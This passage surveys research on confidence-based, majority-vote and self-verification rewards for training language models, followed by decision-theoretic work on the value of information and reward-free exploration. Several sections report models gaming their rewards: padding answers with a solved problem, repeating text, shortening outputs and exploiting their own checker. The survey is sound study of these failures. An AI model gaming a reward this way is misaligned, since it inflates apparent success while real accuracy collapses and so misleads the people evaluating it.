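
Both rewards rise as the model commits itself to one token, whether or not that token is right.

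Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 competition math problems. They compared rewards for self-certainty, for answers verified as correct, and for matching the model's own most common answer. The table gives the percentage correct on two math tests and a programming test.

| Reward | GSM8K (grade-school math) | MATH500 (competition math) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
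|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| Verified answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

A model trained with self-certainty as its reward scored within a few points of one trained on verified answers in math, and it scored higher in programming, even though none of the training problems involved programming. It also began to reason in words before writing code, which may have helped.

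A simpler explanation for some of the improvement in these experiments is that training got the models to use skills they already had. A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, went from 0.2 percent to 71.1 percent on GSM8K. It had scored so badly at first because it responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and it almost certainly could already do much of the necessary arithmetic.

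To test whether their entropy reward only taught models to put answers in the required format, Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct format alone. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76.2 percent on MATH500 before training, 77.4 with the format reward and 82.3 with the entropy reward. On AIME, a set of 30 harder competition problems, the corresponding scores were 11.0, 15.6 and 27.0.

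Format therefore doesn't explain all of the improvement. But in most of these tests, the models trained on the same questions they were later tested on, though without the answers. The exception was GSM8K, which has separate training questions, and there the entropy reward beat the format reward in only three of six models.

### Rewarding agreement

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used a majority vote. The model answers each question 64 times, and a program treats the most common answer as correct:

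r(y) = 1 if y is the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

Majority-vote training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500. On MATH-500, its progress closely followed that of the same model trained on the true answers. Both models were trained on the test questions, but training on one benchmark also improved scores on others. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, majority-vote training lowered the score from 29.1 to 27.7.

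On AIME, the majority vote was right for only 37 percent of questions at first, yet 92 percent of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 12 and the model's ten answers are 5, 5, 3, 8, 9, 11, 14, 20, 21 and 30. The vote wrongly picks 5, but the other eight answers still correctly get 0, so 80 percent of the rewards are correct.

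That percentage is a misleading measure of how useful the rewards are. In the example, only the wrong answer, 5, gets a positive reward, so GRPO makes it more likely. Lucky hits may limit the damage from a bad vote, but they don't explain how a model learns that the answer is 12.

### Early gains, then decline

Zhang and colleagues trained several models with confidence-based rewards and tracked them for 80 steps. Accuracy usually rose for about 20 steps and then fell. With self-certainty as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 52.4 percent to 58.3 percent at step 20, then fell to 45.4 percent at step 80. A version already trained to follow instructions never improved on this test and fell from 63.6 percent to 49.6 percent.

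Some runs ended above their starting point. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on token entropy, still scored 70.2 at step 80, up from 58.7. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, a model with extensive math training, rose from 53.2 to 67.0 when trained on self-certainty, and its score hadn't begun to decline.

In the case Zhang and colleagues examined most closely, the early gain came entirely from better formatting. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B got 291 of 496 problems right, but 31 of those answers were in the wrong format. After 20 training steps, it got 289 right, with one in the wrong format. By step 40, the number of right answers had fallen to 261. Zhang and colleagues give 235, but they seem to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers, since they also report an accuracy of 52.6 percent, which matches 261.

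They attribute the decline to overconfidence. As training continued, the models used fewer words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe", which often introduce a check or a different approach. In one example, before training on entropy, Qwen3-1.7B correctly found that the remainder of a polynomial division was −13x + 3, then kept checking until it ran out of space. After 80 steps of training, it added the x terms incorrectly, answered −5x + 3 and stopped.

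### The sharpening theorem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that all these methods "sharpen" the model's output toward answers that were already likely. Their main theorem covers the majority vote, and they extend the analysis to the confidence rewards.

The training objective includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the previous version of the model. Given this penalty, the best the model can do in one round is multiply the probability of the majority answer by e^(1/β) and then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the majority answer starts with probability p, it ends the round with

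p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose a model answers A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent of the time, and e^(1/β) is 2. After one round, the probability of A rises to 1.2/(1.2 + 0.4), or 75 percent. The table shows the model's accuracy, in percent, over further rounds.

| Round | Accuracy if A is right | Accuracy if B is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 75 | 25 |
| 2 | 86 | 14 |
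| 3 | 92 | 8 |
| 5 | 98 | 2 |

The training is the same in both columns because the reward doesn't depend on which answer is right. If B were right, a verifiable reward would raise it from 40 percent toward 100. So even if verified training mostly makes existing answers more common, it does this for the right ones.

According to the theorem, the majority answer's probability approaches 100 percent and every other answer's approaches zero. The different lines of reasoning that lead to the majority answer keep their relative probabilities. He and colleagues assume that the most common answer never changes and that each round makes it more common. These assumptions aren't quite enough to prove the theorem, because the majority answer's probability could rise by smaller and smaller amounts and level off at, say, 70 percent. Real updates also go only part of the way to the best p′, so the probabilities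 may change more slowly than the table suggests.

The most common answer is also less stable when the model gives few answers. In the 60/40 example, B outvotes A about 17 percent of the time with eight answers and about 4 percent with 64. An unlucky early vote could start moving the model toward B. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats the vote's reliability as varying from prompt to prompt when the number of answers is limited.

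Whether sharpening raises average accuracy depends on how often the model's most likely answer is right. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and on each question it gives one answer 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. If the more likely answer is right on 70 of the questions, sharpening raises average accuracy from 54 to 70 percent. If it is right on only 30, sharpening lowers average accuracy from 46 to 30 percent. A user could get the same final accuracy without training by asking the original model each question many times and taking the most common answer.

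However, the theorem treats each question separately, whereas one network answers them all. On a set of high-school competition problems, Zuo and colleagues' smaller model ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original majority vote. Under the theorem, it should have stopped there. The model's most common answers to some questions must have changed during training, perhaps because what it learned from one question helped with another.

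### What happens in longer runs

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 math problems. At first, the majority-vote reward worked at least as well as a reward based on the true answers. Later, the model's answers became more consistent with each other while its accuracy on other tests fell. Changing the training settings delayed the decline, but even with the most stable settings it came after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems.

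Other rewards failed in different ways. One was the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. With entropy rewards, which average over tokens, the model learned to repeat itself because repeated text is easy to predict, similar to what the robot stuck against the end wall did.

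Zhao and colleagues found another failure when they measured self-certainty with a fixed copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model being trained began adding an already solved problem to its answers, which raised its reward while its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when they measured self-certainty with the current version of the model instead. Longer runs by He and colleagues suggest that using the current version slows the decline in accuracy but may not stop it.

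He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, training only increased the model's confidence in its original answer, right or wrong. In two cases the model switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and in one case it switched from right to wrong.

### Why small datasets are safer

Training on only 32 or 128 problems prevented the decline, at least for the 600 steps that He and colleagues tested, but training on 512 or more did not. They suggest that a model can become certain about a few answers through small, local changes, whereas becoming certain about thousands changes how it responds in general. In support of this, they found that the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original as the one trained on 32.

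They also chose 32 problems for which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. The model became certain of its wrong answers, yet its scores on two other math tests improved. Local changes could explain unchanged scores, but not higher ones. The model may have learned something unrelated to the answers, such as a better format or when to stop.

He and colleagues propose using the decline to choose which models are worth training with verified rewards. Their "model collapse step" is the training step at which fewer than 1 percent of a model's majority-vote rewards are correct. A model whose most common answers are usually right should take longer to reach this step. Across seven models, those that reached it later also gained more from training with verified rewards, and measuring the collapse step used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training.

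Seven models is a small sample. Although He and colleagues claim that the measure needs no true answers, they define a correct reward as one that matches the reward the true answer would give, so it isn't clear how anyone could identify the collapse step without knowing those answers.

### Gains from meaningless rewards

If a model can improve while becoming certain of wrong answers, its reward may not need to carry any information about the right ones. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models such as Qwen2.5-Math improved substantially even with random or incorrect rewards, according to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026). *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such "spurious" rewards: one is 1 or 0 at random, another is 1 only for wrong answers, and the third is 1 for matching a majority answer that is known to be wrong.

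The random-reward result is the hardest to explain. If a coin flip decides each reward, right and wrong answers both have an average advantage of zero, so one would expect training to have no consistent effect.

One explanation is that the models had already seen the test questions, so almost any training might make them recite remembered answers more often. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks for signs of this recall inside the network, but it counts a question as already memorized if the model gets it right only after training. This assumes part of what the paper needs to show, since the model could also have learned to solve the question.

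*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that its authors believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen. They focus on clipping, GRPO's limit on how much a single update can change a token's probability. They argue that when rewards are random, clipped updates mainly change the entropy of the model's outputs. If the updates lower that entropy, random rewards could sharpen the model much as a confidence reward does.

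Meaningless rewards don't help every model. Prabhudesai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct random rewards and got 77.4 percent on MATH500 and 15.6 percent on AIME, the same scores as with the format reward. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards made performance collapse. But many of the most impressive results for confidence and majority rewards come from Qwen2.5 models, so those studies need a random reward as a control. Zuo and colleagues' results with Llama models are useful because they come from a different model family. Majority voting raised LLaMA-3.1-8B from 48.6 to 63.7 percent on MATH-500, a smaller gain than Qwen2.5-Math-7B's but still large.

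### Can a better vote solve the problem?

Several papers from 2026 try to make majority voting more reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to steer the model away from unlikely answers. If the threshold were 80 percent, for example, a model that split 60/40 between two answers would get no reward for either. This prevents sharpening when the model is unsure, but a wrong answer with 90 percent of the vote would still earn a reward.

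*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that voting throws away information. B got 40 percent of the vote but receives a reward of 0, the same as an answer that appeared once. Giving B some credit would slow the move toward A, which helps if B is right but hurts if A is right. The vote counts alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop, in which a popular wrong answer earns reward and becomes more popular, and proposes checking answers with tools. This is more promising because running a calculation can reveal that a unanimous answer is wrong, but it reintroduces an outside check.

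### Problems that a computer can check

An outside check can come from software instead of people. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, a model writes its own programming problems and then tries to solve them. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out the part it isn't shown. For example, given a program that doubles a number and adds 1, it might predict the output for 5 or find an input that gives 11. It might also have to write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Python runs the code to check the answers.

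The model receives one reward for solving problems and another for setting them. If s is the share of attempts that solve a problem, the reward for setting it is

r = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise

The formula is meant to favor problems that are difficult but possible, much as rewards for learning progress do, but it measures difficulty rather than progress. Suppose a program scrambles a large number so thoroughly that the model can only guess the last digit of the output, with a 10 percent chance of being right. With eight attempts, the model earns an average reward of 0.47 for setting this problem, almost the same as the 0.50 it earns for a problem it solves half the time. The model could therefore keep setting problems from which it learns nothing, just as a curious agent can keep watching a noisy television.

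Training with this method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score across math and programming from 40.2 to 50.4. The best rival model, trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected, scored 48.6 overall but did better at math, averaging 41.6 compared with 39.1. The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training, since the original model had already learned from a great deal of human writing and code.

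A model that sets its own problems still faces the limits of sharpening unless something else checks the answers. He and colleagues point to R-Zero, which also generates its own problems but decides the answers by majority vote, and they classify its reward as intrinsic. When Python checks the answers, the result doesn't depend on how confident the model is, but the reasoning behind the answers goes unchecked. Zhao, Wu and colleagues report that a Llama model trained this way sometimes produced worrying reasoning, and they call for work on safer training.

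He and colleagues also tested self-verification, in which the model judges its own answers. They used a puzzle called Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 34 from 4, 6 and 7 takes some searching, but checking that 4 × 7 + 6 = 34 is easy. The model wrote a solution, then answered a separate prompt asking whether it was correct, and that answer was used as the reward. The rewards became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checker, but their accuracy then recovered while the model's true success rate kept rising. A model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60 percent to more than 80 percent.

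He and colleagues call this an external reward because it relies on checking an answer being easier than finding one. That label seems generous, since the verdict still comes from the model. Unlike a confidence reward, this reward makes the model redo the arithmetic, so it may catch a mistake. But if the model calculates 7 × 8 as 54 both times, it will reward itself for an error that a check in Python would catch.

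## Can the value of information be measured without a goal?

Running a calculation can show that an answer is right, but not whether it was worth finding out. In decision theory, the value of a piece of information is how much it raises the payoff that someone can expect from a choice. Let θ be an unknown fact, a an action, u(a, θ) the payoff, and X a signal, meaning an observation whose probabilities may depend on θ. Then

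value of X = E[maxₐ E(u(a, θ) | X)] − maxₐ E(u(a, θ))

The first term is the expected payoff from picking the best action after seeing the signal, and the second is the expected payoff from choosing without seeing it.

If the signal is free, its value can't be negative, because the agent could ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with coherent preferences would rather collect free evidence than ignore it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes two forerunners of the proof, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Good's result assumes that the agent has exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under plausible existing theories of how agents with imprecise beliefs should choose, the result doesn't extend to them. An example of an imprecise belief is a chance of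 "between 30 and 60 percent".

### One signal, three bets

Suppose the robot's owner doesn't know whether the door to the charger is open or whether the sun will reach the windowsill. Each has a probability of one half, and the two are independent. In each bet, a correct guess pays 10 and a wrong one pays nothing, so the owner expects 5 without a signal. The table gives the value of three signals for three different bets.

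| Signal | Is the door open? | Is the sill sunny? | Are the two answers the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the door | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the sill | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Shows both | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The door signal is worth 5 or nothing, depending on the bet. In the last column, neither fact is worth anything alone, but the two together are worth 5. The value of information also depends on the available actions, not just the payoffs. *Entropy, Information, and Decision* gives the example of a used car that may need a valve job. Knowing whether it does is worth money only to someone who could buy the car.

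Even so, the signal that shows both facts is at least as good as either of the others in every column, and would be in any column we added, because someone who knows both facts can always ignore one of them.

### Blackwell's order

The statistician David Blackwell turned this observation into a general ranking of experiments. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) calls one experiment more informative than another if it allows results at least as good in every possible decision problem, a definition Blackwell took from H. F. Bohnenblust, Lloyd Shapley and Seymour Sherman. He compared this definition with a condition that doesn't mention decisions, namely that adding noise to the first experiment's signal could produce the second's.

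For example, suppose one camera is right 90 percent of the time about whether the door is open, and another is right 70 percent of the time. The owner of the first camera can imitate the second by reversing a quarter of its reports at random. The altered reports are correct with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.70. The owner of the second camera can't imitate the first, because no random alteration will make its reports more accurate.

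If noise can turn signal A into signal B, A is at least as good as B for every decision, because anyone with A could add the noise and act exactly as they would have with B. The converse is that if A is at least as good as B for every decision, some way of adding noise to A must produce B. This is harder to prove. In 1951, Blackwell could prove it only for two hypotheses. Sherman and Charles Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof without that restriction.

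Information can be ranked without depending on anyone's goal or treating information as a means to a payoff. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) compared experiments by the accuracy of the beliefs they produce. He used every scoring rule under which honestly reporting one's probabilities gets the best expected score, and found that this yields Blackwell's comparison again.

However, Blackwell's order doesn't rank every pair of signals. The door signal and the sill signal each answer one yes-or-no question, but adding noise to one can't produce the other, so the order leaves them unranked. It has to, because each is better for one of the bets in the table. The order also depends on which possibilities someone has listed. If the list doesn't distinguish sunny days from cloudy ones, the sill signal counts as pure noise.

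### What choice does Lindley's measure hide?

An agent that has to decide where to look next needs a way to compare every pair of signals. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed to measure a signal by the expected fall in uncertainty, for cases where the aim is to gain knowledge and not to reach a decision:

I(θ; X) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | X)]

This is the information gain that some curious agents use as a reward. It gives every signal a number, so it can rank any two of them. The door and sill signals each provide 1 bit, and the signal that shows both provides 2.

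The measure depends on what the agent believed beforehand. If the sill is sunny 90 percent of the time, a signal about it provides only 0.47 bits, so the door signal ranks higher. But someone betting on the sill can expect 9 without a signal and 10 with the sill signal, and still gains nothing from the door signal, so Lindley's measure ranks the two signals in the wrong order for that person.

Using the logarithm is also a choice, though a less obvious one. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, showed that maximizing expected information is a special case of maximizing expected payoff, where the decision is which probabilities to report and the payoff is the logarithm of the probability given to the truth. With four equally likely combinations of door and sill, someone with no information reports ¼ for each and scores log₂ ¼, or −2. Knowing about the door lets them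 report ½ for each of the two remaining combinations and score −1, so the door signal is worth 1.

Other payoffs give different rankings. *Changes in Utility as Information* considers a payoff of 1 for naming the exact truth and 0 otherwise. Suppose a camera shows both the door and the sill but works only 45 percent of the time. It provides 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 bits, so it is slightly worse than the door signal by Lindley's measure. But someone using the camera can name the right combination with probability 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.25, or about 59 percent, compared with 50 percent for someone who sees only the door.

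Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem, and they work out which measures qualify. Many do, and Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, notes that statisticians don't universally agree on what counts as a measure of information. Lindley's measure is a reasonable default for someone who doesn't know what the information will be for. But its ranking of signals that Blackwell's order leaves unranked depends on one particular payoff, under which halving the number of equally likely possibilities always has the same value.

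### Comparing ways of exploring

An exploring agent chooses between whole streams of observations, and an early choice can affect everything it sees later. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) applies Blackwell's comparison to this case. The agent doesn't know which of a set of possible worlds it is in. A policy that runs for a fixed number of steps produces a history of actions and observations. The probability of each history depends on the world, so the history is a signal about the world.

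To compare two policies, π and ρ, they ask whether a program could take a history from π and turn it into a convincing imitation of a history from ρ. The program, called a decoder, can use random numbers but doesn't know which world produced the history. For each world, the error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of the imitated histories and those of the real ones. Viteri and colleagues take the best decoder and record its error in the world where it does worst:

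δ = min over decoders (max over worlds (error))

Policy π explores at least as well as ρ if, for a ρ-history of any fixed length, δ approaches zero as π runs longer. If ρ does not also explore at least as well as π, then π strictly dominates ρ. Both policies start from the beginning, so an opportunity π permanently loses counts against it.

Viteri and colleagues give an example similar to the door and the sill. The agent's first action reveals one of two unknown bits, and it can never learn the other. It has to guess if it read the wrong bit, so if it picks the first bit with probability s, its error is (1 − s)/2 when imitating a policy that reads the first bit and s/2 when imitating one that reads the second. Always reading the first bit gives errors of 0 and 0.5, while choosing by a fair coin gives 0.25 for both. Policies with the same s are equally good, and none dominates a policy with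 a different s, so a ranking free of goals again doesn't determine which s to choose.

### The alarm that may never ring

In their main example, one option is clearly better, but several intrinsic rewards don't favor it. A machine has an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the agent starts the machine, it permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reports whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes blank. In play mode, the machine doesn't report this, but the display stays on. Each time the agent presses a button, the display shows a color chosen by a fair coin and a digit that depends on the button. In both modes, the agent will notice if the alarm rings.

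The agent already knows how the display works, so playing with it reveals nothing about which world it is in. An agent that inspected can imitate the history of one that played by copying the alarm record, working out the digits from the buttons the other policy chooses, and flipping a coin for the colors.

An agent that played can't reproduce the inspector's first observation from its own history. However long the alarm has been silent, that history is the same whether the alarm will ring later or never. If the decoder reports "it will ring" with probability r, its error is r if the alarm never rings and 1 − r if it does, so one of the two errors is at least 0.5. Inspection therefore strictly dominates every policy that sometimes skips it.

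Viteri and colleagues then work out which policies maximize each intrinsic reward:

- **Visit counts.** The reward is again 1/√n, and after inspection almost every observation is the same blank. Over 100 steps, an inspecting agent can collect at most 20.6, while one that keeps pressing the same play button collects about 31. For any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes this reward skips inspection.
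- **Surprise.** At startup, both modes give the agent an expected 2 bits of surprise. Afterwards, each new color is worth another bit to the player, as with the noisy television.
- **Empowerment.** The player can choose the digit, so the display gives it 1 bit of control whenever it is active. The inspector has no control over a blank display.

With surprise or empowerment, every optimal policy skips inspection, even when the agent gives a lot of weight to distant rewards. This doesn't hold for the count reward if it is summed forever, because the total is then infinite for every policy and can't be used to rank them.

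Three other rewards fail in separate small environments. The first rewards varied actions and varied next states. In its environment, the agent can read an unknown bit, which leads to a single state, or take a random alternative, which leads to either of two states. The best policy reaches these three outcomes equally often, so it reads the bit only a third of the time. A reward for visiting states evenly does worse in a similar environment, where its best policy never reads the bit. With the reward from *Diversity Is All You Need*, optimal policies read the bit at most half the time, because they can label their skills perfectly well by going to states unrelated to the bit.

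These examples show that each reward can fail, but they don't show that it usually does. The alarm environment depends on an irreversible choice and a display that is entertaining but useless. Viteri and colleagues also studied ideal policies, which maximize a reward exactly, and didn't train any agents. An agent that restarted the same machine many times during training might inspect it once and remember what it found, even if the policy it finally learned was always to play.

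### Rewards for changing one's beliefs

Viteri and colleagues also test four rewards that depend on how the agent's beliefs about the world change. One is information gain. The Brier reward sums the squared changes in the probabilities of the worlds, the absolute reward sums the absolute changes, and the Hellinger reward sums the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities. If the agent discounts later rewards, all four lead it to inspect the alarm.

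They differ in an environment with four unknown bits, which make 16 equally likely worlds. One action reveals all four bits at once. Another reveals three of them, one at a time, and never reveals the fourth. The table gives the total undiscounted reward.

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
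| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |

With the absolute reward, each bit learned separately rules out half of the remaining worlds and earns 1, so four bits earn 4. Learning all four at once earns only 1.88, because the probability of the true world rises by 15/16 and the probabilities of the others fall by 15/16 in total. An agent that learns just two bits, one at a time, therefore earns more than one that learns all four at once. Frankel and Kamenica prove that their valid measures are the only payment schemes that never give someone a reason to delay revealing information, which helps explain why information gain and the Brier reward pass this test.

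More generally, Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain and total Brier reward rise with every strict improvement in exploration, provided that the numbers of worlds, actions and observations are finite, the agent starts by giving every world some probability, and the total is undiscounted. The same holds for any reward that adds up to the change in a continuous, strictly convex score of the agent's beliefs. Strict convexity means that replacing two different beliefs with their average always lowers the expected score, so losing relevant evidence always lowers it too.

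The conditions are needed because these rewards measure how much the agent learns on average, while the comparison of policies uses the worst world. With finitely many worlds, the average error limits the error in the worst world. If the least likely world has a probability of 1/16 and the average error is 0.01, the error in any world is at most 0.16.

The alarm has infinitely many possible delays, so there is no least likely world. Viteri and colleagues assume a probability of 1/2 that it never rings, 1/4 that it rings at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on. After ten silent opportunities, an agent that skipped inspection gives a later ring a probability of 1 in 1,025. Over unlimited time, it gains 2 bits of information in total, the same as an agent that inspected. Without discounting, all policies therefore score the same on information gain and on the Brier reward.

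It is debatable whether this is a failure of the rewards or a result of a strict criterion. Someone who trusts those probabilities loses almost nothing by waiting for ten opportunities instead of inspecting, but if the alarm rings at the fiftieth, they would be confidently wrong for a long time. Choosing between the average and the worst case means choosing which mistakes matter, though that isn't the same as choosing a goal.

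The guarantee can extend to some infinite sets of worlds if each world has positive probability, the total information gain is finite, and every sequence of worlds in the set has a subsequence that converges to a world in the set. The alarm worlds don't meet the last condition. As the delay grows, they approach a world in which the machine reports that the alarm will ring but it never does, and that world isn't in the set.

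The results for compression progress, a reward for finding shorter descriptions of past observations, are less complete. In one example, one button reveals an unknown bit and the other shows a coin flip, and the machine then repeats the result forever. If the designers fix the compressor before assigning the buttons, a policy that presses the useless button can earn the maximum total reward in one of the two arrangements. Viteri and colleagues leave open what happens if the compressor also has information about the possible worlds.

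### A score for every improvement

They also construct a score that rises with every strict improvement, even when there are infinitely many worlds:

J(π) = 1 − Σ wⱼℓⱼ(π)

It uses an infinite list of experiments that the agent could have carried out, varied enough to approximate all the others. The error that remains after π has had unlimited time to imitate experiment j is ℓⱼ, and the weights wⱼ are positive and add up to 1. A policy that can imitate every experiment, as inspection can in the alarm environment, gets the top score of 1 whatever the weights are.

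When no policy can, the best policy depends on the weights. Suppose we simplify the list to two experiments, looking at the door and looking at the sill, and the robot can do only one. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 1 − 0.7(1 − s)/2 − 0.3s/2, or 0.65 + 0.2s, so the robot should always look at the door. If we swap the weights, it should always look at the sill. The theorem doesn't favor either set of weights, and an obvious way to choose between them is to ask what the robot will need to know.

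The score also can't be calculated in general, even for an agent with only two possible worlds. Suppose a policy waits while it runs a computer program one step at a time, and reveals the unknown bit only if the program finishes. Because the score allows unlimited time, this policy scores the same as revealing the bit at once if the program finishes, and the same as always waiting if it doesn't. An algorithm that could calculate every policy's score could therefore tell whether any given program will finish. No algorithm can do this, which is also why Solomonoff's predictor can't be built. A score with a fixed deadline avoids the problem.

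Viteri and colleagues calculated such limited scores for 22 small sets of worlds. They planned policies that act for three steps, then measured the largest error in imitating any of 32,768 four-step experiments. Policies chosen to minimize average imitation error did better than those that maximized the Brier reward in 18 sets and worse in two. They designed the analysis after looking at the cases, which weakens this support for the new score. In an earlier test on ten sets, with a different measure of success, a similar score tied with the Brier reward in five sets and did worse in the other five.

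The choice of average error also mattered. Viteri and colleagues compared those policies with others that minimized the largest three-step error while earning at least as much Brier reward. The second group did better in 15 of the 22 sets and worse in six. In 21 of the 22 pairs, neither policy's history could be used to simulate the other's exactly, so each policy must be better for some decision.

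## What does a learner gain or lose by not knowing the goal in advance?

A robot that must be ready for any task needs to know more about its surroundings than a robot with one task, so it should need more experience. How much more matters in practice because people often collect data before they settle on a reward. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives several examples, including an engineer who wants one robot arm to do dozens of jobs and a regulator who needs to check a system against several safety criteria after the data have been collected.

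### Exploring first and getting the reward later

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues turned this into a mathematical problem in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The environment has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps. The agent explores for a number of episodes without seeing any task reward. It then loses access to the environment, receives a reward function that gives between 0 and 1 per step, and has to compute a policy from the data it collected. The policy is good enough if its expected return is within ε of the best possible.

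Their method has four steps:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, train policies on a made-up reward of 1 for being in that state at that step.
2. Run policies picked at random from this collection and record what happens.
3. Tally where each action led, to estimate the transition probabilities.
4. When the reward function arrives, plan with these estimates.

The made-up rewards in the first step mean that this is "pseudo reward-free" learning.

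With high probability, the method succeeds for every possible reward function at once, including one designed to expose its mistakes. It needs about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring constants, logarithms and a smaller term. Jin and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee this with fewer than about H²S²A/ε² episodes. For environments whose transition probabilities can change from step to step, Ridel and Cohen (2026) showed in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that the minimum is about H³S²A/ε², which an existing algorithm already achieves. For a single reward known in advance, the figure is H³SA/ε², so not knowing the reward multiplies the number of episodes needed by about S.

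Suppose there are 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, and the policy's return has to be within 0.1 of the best. The formulas give 40 million episodes for one known reward and 4 billion for any reward. The formulas leave out constants and describe the hardest environments of that size, so these numbers are not forecasts, but they suggest when exploring without a task is worthwhile. Such exploration takes about as many episodes as learning 100 known tasks separately, so in the worst case a robot with three tasks should learn each one, while a robot with thousands should explore once. In Keller and colleagues' Craftax results, exploration likewise saved steps overall only if the agent reused what it learned.

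The number of episodes needed also depends on how the agent explores. Jin and colleagues calculated that this number would grow with S⁵ for an earlier method, which maximizes state entropy. With 100 states, S⁵ is a million times S².

### Why being ready for anything is expensive

Suppose a faulty elevator has two buttons, and each takes the robot to one of 100 floors at random. Each floor has a probability close to 1 percent, but the exact probabilities differ between the buttons. If the robot knows that it will earn a reward on floors 1 to 50, it only has to count how often each button leads to those floors. After 1,000 presses of a button, its estimate of the probability of a reward will typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points.

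Now suppose someone who knows the true probabilities reads the robot's log and offers a reward on only the floors that came up more often than expected. The robot will overestimate its chance of reaching them by about 12.5 points, roughly ten times the earlier error. Such errors shrink with the square root of the number of presses, so the robot needs about 100 times as many presses to bring the error back down to its earlier size. Jin and colleagues' proof uses a similar example, repeated at many states.

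The high cost therefore comes from having to be right about every reward at once, including rewards that exploit errors in the data. Ignorance of the reward is much cheaper if nobody chooses it that way. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, considered an agent that will face N tasks but doesn't know what they are while it explores. It needs at most about

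(log N + ι)H⁵SA/ε²

episodes, where ι is another logarithmic term. If ι is 30, going from one task to 1,000 raises this by only 23 percent. The agent explores by Q-learning with a reward of zero plus a bonus proportional to 1/√t the t-th time it tries an action in a given situation, which is essentially a visit-count reward. For one task, its guarantee is the same as that of a similar algorithm that sees the task reward throughout.

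In the 100-state example, however, H⁵SA/ε² also comes to 4 billion. Ridel and Cohen's method for a limited set of tasks has a smaller main term, H³SA/ε², but it adds a second term, H⁴S²A/ε, which is also 4 billion here. The first guarantee offers a real saving when there are many more states for the same number of steps, and the second does when the user wants much greater accuracy.

Even a robot that has to be ready for any reward can ignore states it is very unlikely to reach. Jin and colleagues' method ignores a state at a given step if no policy has a probability of at least ε/(2SH²) of reaching it at that step, or 5 in a million in the example. Each ignored state can add at most H times that probability to the return at each step. Over all states and steps, the total is at most ε/2, or 0.05.

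### When similar states share information

The bounds so far treat every state as unrelated to every other. A robot that has learned how its wheels slip on one carpet must learn it again on the next. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, studied environments where this isn't so. Each state and action has a known list of d features, φ(s, a), and both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in them:

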